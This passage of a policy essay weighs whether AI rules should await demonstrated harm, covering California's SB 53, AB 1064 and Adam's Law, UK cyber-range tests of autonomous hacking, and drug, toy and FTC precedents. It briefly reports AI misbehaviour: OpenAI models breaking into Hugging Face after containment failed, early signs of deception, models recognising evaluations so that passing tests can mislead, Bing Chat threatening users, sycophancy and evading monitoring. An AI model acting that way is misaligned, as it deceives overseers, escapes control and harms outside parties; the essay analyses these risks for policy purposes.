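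The precautionary principle, the opposite of the demonstrated-harm view, holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that this principle already obliges states under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. But such a duty gives states little guidance on which measures to take. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nonproliferation could make catastrophes more likely, the principle would count against some frontier restrictions as well as for them.

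The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI abilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The first mistake is easier to correct. A government cannot reverse a mass-casualty attack, whereas a legislature can repeal a useless reporting duty, although companies that benefit from the duty may resist.

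The evidence has also changed quickly. In May 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) described frontier risks as "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic. By February 2026, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, was citing early signs of deception and of models recognizing their situation, concerns that had been "only theoretical until this year," in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). But the international report, published five months before the attack on Hugging Face, was still cautious about loss of control. It found that systems might show early signs of the relevant behavior but were not yet highly capable of it, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

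### The danger of writing rules too early

Critics of frontier rules also doubt that legislators can write good ones yet. In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Casado and his colleagues argue that a rule about developing AI has to describe the system it covers, but the definition of AI keeps changing, so the description soon goes out of date and leaves loopholes. They also argue that uncertainty about the rules discourages companies from releasing open models, favors established firms that can afford lawyers, and pushes the next generation of builders toward Chinese models. They would instead regulate what people do with AI.

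The history of the 10^26 threshold gives this some support. Bommasani and colleagues reported in June 2025 that developers needed less computing power than before to reach a given level of performance. If that continues, a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models, much as Newsom feared. The complaint about favoring large firms applies less to SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from most of its duties.

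Casper and colleagues respond by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a required nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that poor understanding of AI can be a legitimate reason to delay a ban, but that it is a reason to adopt a reporting requirement, because the reports would improve that understanding. A badly placed threshold also does less damage when only reporting depends on it, because the mistake only makes some companies file unnecessary reports.

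They list 15 aims for rules of this type. Developers could have to register frontier models, assess their risks, allow outside assessments, monitor models after release and report serious incidents. In February 2025, they judged that the United States fully met only one of the 15 aims, because it had a government AI institute. SB 53 has since added several for large developers in California, and most of the statute is process regulation as they define it.

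The distinction is less clear in practice. SB 53 makes a developer follow its own framework, so a company's promise not to release a model above some danger threshold turns a reporting duty into a limit on release. Casper and colleagues also want documentation to change behavior. They would let courts compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, which would give every company a reason to match the best practice in the industry. A developer could fairly reply that such rules require more than paperwork.

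Even so, leaving documentation to companies is a serious problem because they have legal reasons to avoid recording dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that if engineers describe a product's dangers in emails, an opposing lawyer may later show those emails to a jury. A company that follows such advice will have less evidence of danger on file than its engineers know about. If legislators then refuse to act without evidence, they reward the company for not recording it.

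### Which harms leave a record

Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argues that rules for chatbots should be "targeted safeguards that address documented harms" (*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, 2026). Ambrose accepts that child suicides, violent shootings and the radicalization of young people show a clear need for regulation, and wants the rules to cover, among other things, how chatbots handle children's suicidal thoughts.

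Ambrose's main proposal is a "child flag." A parent would set it once on a child's device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child from that content. Adults would not have to prove their age, and chatbot companies would not have to collect more personal information. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, content restrictions, time limits and outright bans. The report therefore conflicts with New York's age checks and the time limits in California's SB 1119, which both became law soon afterwards.

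For Ambrose, a real injury justifies a rule only if the rule addresses the cause without cutting children off from useful tools. This requirement is the most attractive feature of the demonstrated-harm view, and it works best when the cause is known. Ambrose warns against making a scapegoat of sycophancy, whereas Leicht wants to test for it. Both are responding to harm that has already happened, but its cause is still disputed.

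The report is about children and chatbots and takes no position on rules for frontier AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not argue against chatbot laws. As a review on Jotwell points out, their reasoning does not extend to laws on present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes.

Regulators who rely on documented harms can overlook others, because some harms are much easier to document. A teenager's conversations with a chatbot leave a transcript, and grieving parents may take it to court. If someone quietly copies a model's weights, there may be no victim to complain and no record outside the company.

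Casper and colleagues describe several such gaps. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Nobody was hurt, and Microsoft fixed the problems without publishing a report on their causes, so other researchers could not learn from them. A good record can also lead people to overlook danger, as when the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before the 1986 disaster. By contrast, scientists predicted ozone depletion before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led them to look for it.

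One of their arguments is unfair. They print statements about AI beside strikingly similar ones from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels and invite readers to guess which is which. Tobacco's defenders asked for more evidence to delay regulation, but honest people also ask for more evidence when they lack it. The comparison gives legislators a reason to ask who controls the data, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues use the same history more carefully and expressly decline to attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers.

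### Hazard and harm

Much of this dispute concerns the difference between evidence of hazard and evidence of harm. A model's ability to break into a computer network is a hazard. It leads to harm only if someone obtains the model without its safeguards or the model acts on its own. The model must then reach a real network it can exploit, and the defenders must fail to stop it in time. A capability test measures only the model's ability. An actual attack shows that all the other conditions were met too, but investigators can learn from it only about an existing model, and only after somebody has suffered a loss.

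On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published very clear evidence of a hazard. The institute builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and measures whether models can break into them. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it took experts five months to build, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*.

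The institute ran three OpenAI models on it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The results therefore don't show how the public versions would perform against a company that was monitoring its network. The British government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) had similarly cautioned in June that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of the real world.

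Within those limits, the evidence is strong. If the 12 runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78 percent would have had less than a 5 percent chance of winning them all. There is little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra can defeat *this* network under *these* conditions, but the steps between the test and a real victim remain uncertain.

The result also complicates Casado's account of exaggerated warnings. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer." Experts may have overestimated GPT-2, but they can also underestimate AI. A legislature that discounts every forecast because some were too gloomy will be unprepared when a forecast understates the danger.

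But strong evidence of a hazard does not by itself show that a rule for frontier AI is the right response. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the NCSC responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the same policy. They would add that defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses. To justify restrictions on a developer, a legislature would need further evidence that attackers gain more from the model than defenders do, or that defenders need time to catch up.

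Britain could learn this without waiting for anyone's network to fail, but it needed a model with its safeguards off, which outsiders cannot normally obtain. So far the institute has published results on this range only for OpenAI's models, although it expects to test other companies' models. Voluntary cooperation can therefore produce excellent evidence, but a government that depends on it may know much less about a developer that refuses.

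### Which precautions produce evidence

Casper and colleagues' reply supports rules that gather evidence. It gives much weaker support to a rule that makes sense only if the danger is already established, so it supports testing, weight security and control to different degrees.

Capability testing mostly gathers evidence. A legislature can require a test without knowing whether the model is dangerous, because the purpose of the test is to find out. But someone has to decide which dangers to look for, so Casper and colleagues overstate their case when they call all 15 of their aims "fully risk-agnostic." A test for help with biological weapons, for example, already assumes that such help is worth worrying about. Passing a test can also be weaker evidence than failing it. Bommasani and colleagues note that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, so a model that passes may still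 be dangerous, while one that breaks into a network has shown that it can. Tests with the safeguards off also need secure containment. OpenAI's containment failed in one such test, and Hugging Face bore the consequences.

The need for evidence supports process regulation, such as a rule that makes a developer run a test and report the result. A rule that forbids release after a bad result is substantive regulation and needs its own justification. SB 1047 would have gone further toward controlling release than SB 53, which is one reason Casper and colleagues' argument supports the later law more easily than the earlier bill.

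Guarding a model's weights is worth a large expense only if their theft would be dangerous, and guarding them does not show whether the model could help with an attack. Casper and colleagues would only have developers document their security measures in general terms, without requiring them to meet a particular standard. This would show legislators how well protected the weights are, but a developer with poor security could comply by describing it accurately.

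The best argument for a security standard is that the theft of model weights is irreversible, so a legislature that waits for the first catastrophic use will act too late. This argument still needs some evidence that the model is dangerous, which a capability test can supply. But a thief could take the weights before the developer has finished testing them. A sensible rule might therefore require moderate protection for any model large enough to need testing, and stronger protection once the results show a serious hazard. Narayanan and Kapoor, who list the theft of weights among the shocks that society should prepare to absorb, would warn against relying on such a rule.

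Some precautions against loss of control gather evidence, and others restrict the model. Monitoring records what a model attempts, and incident reports let other developers and the government learn from it. Both provide evidence even if most of what they record is harmless. Sandboxes, limits on a model's tools and human approval for risky steps restrict the model in case it misbehaves, though the attempts they block can also be informative. A shutdown mechanism produces almost no evidence until someone needs it. Casper and colleagues ask only that developers document whether they have a shutdown procedure, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to turn their models off.

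Their reply therefore justifies mandatory testing, disclosure, monitoring and incident reports before any catastrophe, which covers most of what SB 53 requires. It does not justify a fixed standard for weight security, compulsory containment or a ban on release. A legislature needs evidence of the particular hazard to impose those, and the quality of that evidence varies. A government institute has now measured the danger from hacking, but Bommasani and colleagues relied heavily on AI companies' reports about their own models for biological weapons. Outside assessment would be better evidence, and a requirement for it is among the first rules Casper and colleagues would adopt.

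## The view that child and consumer protection can be extended to testing before release

Casper and colleagues want outsiders to test AI so that governments can learn about the technology from the results. Many child-safety groups also want outside testing, but their reason is that they think a company selling something to children should first show that it is safe, as makers of toys and medicines already must.

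Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, compares AI products to car seats. He told Transformer that anyone who builds a new car seat is "going to have to go through some testing," and that nobody can use the seat if the child flies through the car window. American safety rules for car seats specify a simulated 30-mile-an-hour frontal crash with a child-sized dummy and limit the forces on its head and chest. The rules apply even to a seat that has never hurt anyone, because crashes involving other seats have already shown what can happen to a child.

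Weiss's comparison is one way to answer the demand that harm be shown before a product is regulated. If teenagers have died after long conversations with some chatbots, legislators can treat those deaths as a reason to require testing of new chatbots, without waiting for each one to harm someone.

Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics who studies children's safety online, told Transformer that governments can regulate the harms a product causes or the process of making it. She prefers the second approach, often called safety by design, because it better "future proofs" the rules against risks nobody has thought of yet. A company that has to look for dangers before release might find problems that a ban on sexual conversations with minors wouldn't address. Livingstone adds that adults are just as vulnerable to a flattering chatbot, so they would benefit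 too.

Her proposal covers more than Weiss's car-seat example but is less definite. A crash test checks for a known danger against a set pass mark, while under a duty to look for dangers, someone must first decide what to look for and how much risk is acceptable.

Transformer's article suggests that such testing, if applied broadly, could help prevent frontier models from assisting with weapons or escaping human control. Weiss makes the more modest claim that asking what a product does that is harmful, and how to stop it, would help more people than just children.

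Conservative family groups have asked for the same kind of testing. In May 2025, representatives of more than 50 organizations signed a National Declaration on AI and Kids' Safety. Lucas (2025), in *Coalition Calls for Lawmakers, Tech Industry to Make AI Safer for Kids*, reports that the signatories included staff of the conservative Heritage Foundation and Ethics and Public Policy Center and of the left-leaning Issue One. They called for regular third-party audits and for companies to test future products extensively "with minors before release instead of after."

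Researchers can watch children try out a homework tutor, but they cannot ethically test whether a chatbot encourages suicide by giving it to suicidal children. They have to simulate those conversations, just as crash testers use dummies.

The demand has since spread abroad. Biometric Update's *Pressure grows for AI regulation focused on children’s safety* describes a joint statement by more than 100 organizations, coordinated by the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group. The organizations complain that governments too often deal with individual harms after they occur. Their first recommendation is that companies show that systems affecting children are safe before bringing them to market. This would place the burden of proof on the company, a much stronger demand than requiring an audit.

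### The audits in AB 1064

Common Sense Media sponsored California's AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, which would have put much of this into law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill in February 2025. It would have required developers to classify their systems by potential harm to children and evaluate the riskiest ones before and after deployment, according to her office's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces Groundbreaking Bill to Regulate AI Use for Children* (2025).

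The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1064* (2025), an analysis of the April version, explains how this would have worked. A new nine-member state board would have written the detailed rules by January 2028. Developers would then have weighed the likelihood and severity of foreseeable harm to children against a product's benefits and placed the product in one of four categories:

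- **Prohibited risk.** Developers would have had to take reasonable steps to keep children from using the product. This category included companion chatbots that could foreseeably attempt therapy, create a harmful emotional attachment or manipulate a child into harmful behavior.
- **High risk.** Developers would have had to assess the product before and after release. Examples included software that grades or disciplines pupils and systems that target advertising at children.
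- **Moderate and low risk.** These products would have needed no such assessments.

Developers would also have had to register their products, report incidents and, from July 2028, undergo independent third-party audits. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation, and children who suffered actual harm could have sued.

The bill would have required assessments before release mainly for products other than companion chatbots, such as school software. The most worrying chatbots would have been banned for children, so the bill's approach to them differed somewhat from Weiss's approach to car seats. Even so, a developer would have needed some kind of test to find out whether the ban covered its chatbot.

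The scheme would have covered AI systems that children were likely to use, that processed children's personal information or that were applied directly to children. ChatGPT would have qualified, but a model used only by a company's engineers normally would not. The scheme would have addressed only harms to a child's health, safety, privacy, education or access to services. A developer could therefore have passed every audit without checking whether its model could help an adult make a nerve agent.

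Industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, called the theory behind the bill a "moral panic" that lacked good evidence. They cited a study that found no evidence that the link between teenagers' use of digital technology and mental health problems was getting stronger, though they admitted that no such study had looked directly at chatbots. In response, the committee's analysis cited the lawsuits, including the one over Sewell Setzer's death. A few lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots harm children, so they are a better reason to require a test, which could help answer that question, than to ban a product.

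Legislators later removed the assessments and audits and limited the bill to companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) reports that the bill's supporters attributed these changes to the state's budget problems, but it also says that the Senate removed provisions that had "raised opposition concerns." Both explanations are plausible, since a new state board costs money and industry groups had opposed the bill from the start.

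The final version barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behavior. These included encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations and excessively validating a child's beliefs. Opponents replied that no general-purpose chatbot could meet this standard. For example, ordinary advice about losing weight might encourage an eating disorder in a child who had not mentioned having one.

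Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but warned that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. He argued that teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely, and promised to work with the legislature on another bill in 2026.

We can learn little from the veto about the case for testing, because the bill contained no tests by then. If anything, Newsom's objection makes Weiss's approach look better. A car seat maker has to meet a stated standard, not prove that its seat could never let a child get hurt, and that leaves room for useful products that are not perfectly safe.

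### Adam's Law

In early 2026, Common Sense Media joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child-safety advocates and civil society groups objected, partly because they wanted the legislature to handle the issue, and the two sponsors dropped it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) traces two bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, to the measure's framework. SB 1119, now known as Adam's Law, passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*.

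The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), restores a form of assessment before release. From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it offers a new or substantially modified companion chatbot in California. It must summarize the results of any evaluations it has run for each type of harm the law covers and explain its methods. If it relied only on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), it must justify running no other tests. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it found.

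An independent auditor checks whether the operator has complied, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury (CalMatters, *SB 1119*, 2026). Under the July draft, operators would have sent their audit reports to the attorney general. Under the final law, according to its official summary, the attorney general may instead request a report "for cause" and must keep it confidential.

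Adam's Law is closer to Livingstone's regulation of process than to a crash test. The operator chooses the tests, the law sets no general pass mark, and no official has to approve the chatbot before release. A company that tests badly might satisfy much of the law by describing its tests accurately, but it could still be sued if it failed to take reasonable measures and a child was hurt.

The law also defines harm narrowly. The assessment covers physical, financial, psychological, privacy and discrimination harms, but only those "caused by the child's use of a companion chatbot." If an adult used the same model to build a weapon, the resulting deaths would fall outside the assessment, even if the victims were children. The law exempts chatbots that a company offers only to its own workers. So although it applies before release, it doesn't cover most of the dangers that motivated SB 53.

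Still, this child-safety law introduced a requirement for independent audits of AI in September 2026. California had enacted no such requirement as of July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) points out that legislators had dropped independent audits from SB 53, AB 1064 and SB 243. SB 53's auditors would have checked each year whether a large developer was following its own safety protocol.

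Illinois shows that legislators can be persuaded to require audits without children having died. Its SB 315 is a frontier law similar to California's SB 53. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, it is the first to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Child safety may have made audits easier to pass in California, but it was not the only possible argument for them.

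Industry groups in California objected to audits on more practical grounds, describing the market for AI auditors as "virtually non-existent," with no common standards or way to discipline a bad auditor. SB 813 would have addressed this by creating a state commission to write standards for assessing AI, including frontier models. Such standards would be useful for auditing both suicide and cyberattack risks, though the two audits would still need different experts.

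### Medicines and toys

American consumer law has twice responded to harm by requiring tests before sale. In 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in liquid form. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent related to antifreeze, and added raspberry flavoring. The company tested the product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, for taste, smell and appearance, but not for toxicity. The elixir killed about 100 people, many of them children.

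No law had required the company to test the medicine for safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the label was false. The word "elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol, and it did not. If the company had called it a "solution," the agency could not legally have seized it, even though it had killed people.

Congress had been considering a new drug law since 1933. After the deaths, it added a requirement that companies send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. This became part of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The agency could refuse the application, but if it did nothing within a set period, the company could begin selling.

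The 1938 law supports Weiss's argument because it covered every new drug, including those from companies that had never hurt anyone. It supports Livingstone's too, because Congress made companies responsible for showing that new drugs were safe, rather than just banning diethylene glycol. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly asked for better evidence of safety and never approved it. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. Congress had not been thinking of birth defects in 1938, but the law gave an official the power to refuse any new drug that had not been shown to be safe.

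The second case involved a well-known danger. In 2007, companies recalled millions of toys, including Thomas & Friends trains and Fisher-Price characters, because their paint contained too much lead, which can damage a child's brain. The United States had banned lead paint on toys in 1978, so these toys broke an existing safety rule, whereas the elixir had been legal apart from its label. The problem was that the law did not require an independent check before the toys reached shops.

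The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 lowered the limits for lead and required third-party testing of children's products. Before selling a product, a manufacturer or importer must have samples pass tests at a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts. Legislators did not need to trace a child's brain damage to a specific toy, because decades of research had established how lead affects children and laboratories can measure the amount in paint.

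In both cases the required test would probably have caught the original problem. Giving the elixir to a few animals would have revealed the poison, and testing a paint sample would have revealed the lead. Whether a test would have caught the original problem is a good standard for deciding how far an injury can justify requiring it. The injury shows that the danger is real, and the test lets the next company find the same danger in time.

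Chatbots only partly meet this standard. The California Legislature recounts that in 2025 OpenAI withdrew part of an update to GPT-4o four days after release because the model had become too flattering. If users could spot the problem that quickly, the company could plausibly have found it before release. But the conversations the Raines describe lasted for months, and testing a chatbot with a few questions about suicide could easily miss what happens after thousands of messages.

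Testing products before sale also has drawbacks. Patients may wait years for a drug that would have helped them, and these patients are harder to count than those harmed by a bad drug. Small toymakers complained that laboratory fees could make their products unprofitable, and in 2011 Congress eased the testing rules for them. These drawbacks are a reason to choose tests carefully, and they matter more when nobody knows whether a test works.

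### Abuse images and flattery

A more recent British plan applies the same reasoning to AI. It would let authorized testers check whether models can generate child abuse images, and it began in November 2025 as an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Ministers would choose the testers, who could include the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and works to have them removed.

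The British tests are the closest precedent for a frontier capability test, because the tester examines the model itself and the danger comes from a malicious user. Like some tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, they can also produce something so harmful that the law has to control who runs them. But the British tests are voluntary, so a developer that doesn't want to know the results can decline to run them.

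It is also easier to test whether a model can produce abuse images than whether it can help someone make a weapon. The image itself is harmful, so a tester can see whether the model has made one. Instructions for growing a pathogen cause harm only if someone follows them successfully, and a responsible tester would not release the pathogen to find out whether it does harm.

The second example is a December 2025 letter to major AI companies about sycophantic and delusional responses, in which attorneys general from 42 US states and territories asked the companies to test models before release and allow outside audits. They supported the request with an established consumer-protection concept, describing such responses as "dark patterns," or designs that undermine people's ability to choose freely. However, the letter could not impose a legal duty, so the companies were free to refuse unless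 existing law already required what it asked for.

Researchers can measure at least part of what worried the officials. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a Stanford study in which AI answers validated users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often on average than human answers did. The committee traces this sycophancy to the stage of training in which developers use human feedback to make a model more helpful, so a developer has good reason to look for it in the model before building a chatbot for children or anyone else.

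The resulting rules and proposals differ in what a failed test would mean:

| | What the test looks for | Who tests or checks | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 drug law | Any danger from a new drug in its intended use | The company, with review by the FDA | The FDA can refuse the application |
| 2008 children's product law | Lead and other hazards covered by safety standards | An accepted outside laboratory | The company may not sell the product |
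| AB 1064, original version (never enacted) | Significant harm to a child | The developer, with independent audits | The developer must keep children away from prohibited products |
| Adam's Law | Harm from a child's own use of a companion chatbot | The operator, with independent audits | The operator must take reasonable measures against the risk |
| British testing plan | A model's ability to generate child abuse images | Authorized developers and charities | The plan itself does not block release |

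### Weapons and loss of control as known harms

These rules and proposals all followed harm that people already understood, at least broadly, and then applied to new products that had not hurt anyone. Whether they support testing frontier AI before release depends on whether loss of control or help with weapons counts as a known type of harm.

*Beyond Safetyism*, an essay on conservative AI policy in American Affairs, gives a reason to doubt that child and consumer protection can be extended to testing before release. It distinguishes a model's capabilities from its interface, meaning the way it presents itself to users. Most of the harms the essay warns about come from the interface, because a chatbot that seems attentive and humanlike leads children to confide in it and trust it too much. The same model would be much less seductive if it answered in a flat, mechanical tone. The essay therefore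 calls for mandatory age checks, but concedes that these would do nothing about rogue models, biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

Because of this distinction, a child-safety test can't be relied on to catch catastrophic risks as well. A developer could make a chatbot less warm and engaging without removing any of its information about pathogens. The distinction is less clear for deception, which may affect a model's developer as well as its users, but flattery and evasion of monitoring still need separate tests.

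The more promising argument is that the principle of testing before release extends to frontier AI, even though the existing product tests do not. Product rules already protect people who never bought the product. Brake standards protect pedestrians as well as drivers, and aviation rules protect people on the ground. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this comparison in a June 2026 essay quoted in the committee's analysis of SB 813. He wants qualified third parties to test powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a model that failed to meet high safety standards could be blocked from release, as an unsafe aircraft can be.

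Amodei's proposal is framed as consumer protection but does not rely on injuries to consumers. His company would have to comply with such rules, but it could afford them more easily than a new competitor could. The comparison with aircraft is also weakened by a difference in evidence. Aviation regulators can draw on a long record of crashes and a good understanding of how metal, engines and pilots fail. AI testers have much less to work with, and the size of the gap varies from one danger to another.

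Cyberattacks fit the comparison best. Hackers have shut down hospitals and stolen customers' money for years, so the harm is already known. Testers can also build a realistic target, as the AI Security Institute did, and see whether a model can break in. They are measuring whether a new product can cause a known kind of harm, which is roughly what the FDA asks about a new drug.

Biological and chemical weapons are a harder case. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, but neither attack involved AI. The elixir deaths showed Congress that an untested medicine could kill, whereas no attack has yet shown that an untested model can give an attacker decisive help. Anyone making the argument therefore has to combine evidence from past attacks with test results suggesting that a model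 could assist a future one.

That is a reasonable argument for requiring a test, since the possible harm is enormous. But it relies mostly on hazard evidence and the general principle that a company should check a dangerous product before selling it. Injuries to children and consumers are now only a small part of the argument. Someone who rejects hazard evidence as a basis for law would not be persuaded by the elixir case.

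Loss of control is the risk that fits this approach least well. Industrial accidents are partly comparable, because machines have often done things their operators could not stop in time, but none of those machines tried to evade monitoring. AI testers also have no equivalent of a limit on lead content. One real incident, in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, makes the danger less speculative, but it does not yet establish what test result would count as safe. Livingstone's duty to look for unknown risks is more suitable here than Weiss's pass mark.

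The timing of the tests also limits the precedents. The 1938 and 2008 laws apply before a company sells its product, and Adam's Law applies before an operator offers a chatbot to users, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months without triggering any of them. However, after some American women received thalidomide in loosely regulated trials, Congress tightened control in 1962 over experimental drugs as well as those on sale, because trials already exposed patients to the drugs. A similar argument might cover an internal model that can reach other people's computers, but not one that can affect only its developer.

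### Locks for dangerous products

The precedents give almost no support to rules on the security of model weights. Stealing car seats does not make them more dangerous, and crash tests and paint tests do not assess factory security. AB 1064's audits would have examined effects on children, and the British tests examine what a model can generate, so neither addresses whether its weights could be stolen.

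Consumer law has sometimes required companies to protect their products from criminals. In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules, and the FDA then required tamper-resistant packaging. That rule protects people who buy the medicine, whereas securing an AI model's weights against theft would mostly protect people who have no dealings with the developer.

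Rules on opioids are a better comparison. American law requires manufacturers to keep the most tightly controlled drugs in safes or vaults because thieves might sell them to people they would harm, even though the drugs may be safe for patients who take them as prescribed. But these storage rules come from the law on controlled substances and apply only after the government has decided that a drug is dangerous in the wrong hands. A government could make a similar decision about a model after testing its ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, but a test of how the model treats children would not provide the evidence for that decision.

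## Whether existing law must wait for an injury

Congress passed new statutes after the elixir deaths and the lead-paint recalls. State attorneys general and private groups now want courts to use older laws, mostly consumer protection statutes, to control AI developers. Whether those laws can apply before anyone is hurt depends largely on what the plaintiff asks for. Someone who wants compensation nearly always has to show an injury, but a regulator who wants a court to stop a dangerous practice often doesn't. The danger still has to be more than a bare possibility, and judges disagree about how likely the harm must be.

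### The unfairness test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." Deceptive practices mislead people, while unfairness covers practices that hurt people even if the company told no lies. Under section 5(n) of the FTC Act, which Congress added in 1994, the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers," consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

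Suppose a developer keeps the weights of a model that is very good at hacking on badly protected servers. Nobody has stolen them yet.

The FTC can act against a practice that "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury, so it need not wait for an injury. If a frontier AI developer has caused none, the FTC would have to rely on "likely," which Congress did not define. In 1984 the FTC found that International Harvester had acted unfairly by not properly warning farmers that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors. Among the users of some 1.3 million tractors, about a dozen had been seriously burned. A rare accident can therefore be enough, but in that case the FTC acted after people had been hurt.

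**Substantial injury.** In a 1980 policy statement that Congress later drew on, the FTC counted a small harm to many people, or a significant risk of concrete harm, as substantial. It excluded "merely speculative" harms and, in most cases, emotional ones. A cyberattack that closes a hospital would easily qualify. A teenager's emotional dependence on a chatbot is a harder case unless it leads to something like self-harm. These examples count against the view that consumer law suits chatbots but not frontier models.

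Injury to consumers can include harm to people who aren't the company's customers, so it could cover the victims of a stolen model, who would mostly be strangers to the developer. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a website let people create and send checks without confirming that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to drain the accounts of people who had never heard of the site, and a federal appeals court held the company responsible.

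The injury must be one that consumers could not reasonably avoid, which is the easiest part of the test to meet for frontier risks. A hospital patient, for example, can't do anything about a developer's server security. A company sued over a chatbot, by contrast, can argue that the user could have stopped using it or that a parent could have stepped in.

To decide whether benefits outweigh the risk, the FTC would consider what consumers would lose if the developer spent more on security or released its models later. Customers lose little when a developer secures its model weights, but could lose a lot if it delays a useful model for a year of testing. The FTC would therefore need better evidence of danger to require such a delay.

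The unfairness test restricts the FTC, not legislatures. Congress or a state can require testing without showing that a failure to test is unfair. States also have their own consumer laws, some of which are looser than the federal one.

### Hotels, a laboratory and some routers

Data security is the closest precedent for securing model weights, because in both cases a company's carelessness lets a criminal hurt somebody else. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computer systems three times. The FTC alleged that they took the payment details of more than 619,000 customers and that over $10.6 million in fraud followed. It also alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text and allowed easily guessed passwords.

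Wyndham replied that the FTC had no power over cybersecurity and that a business doesn't treat its customers unfairly when criminals rob it. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). It reasoned that a company can be responsible for a foreseeable injury even if a thief is the more direct cause. The court added that conduct can be unfair under the FTC Act before anyone is injured, but it didn't need that point to decide the case because the thefts had already happened. Wyndham settled a few months later and agreed to a security program with yearly assessments.

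An AI developer therefore couldn't escape an unfairness claim just by blaming the thief. But thieves take card numbers to commit fraud, and usually commit it soon after, whereas someone who steals model weights still has to run the model, use it against a target and succeed. The FTC would have to show that all of this was likely.

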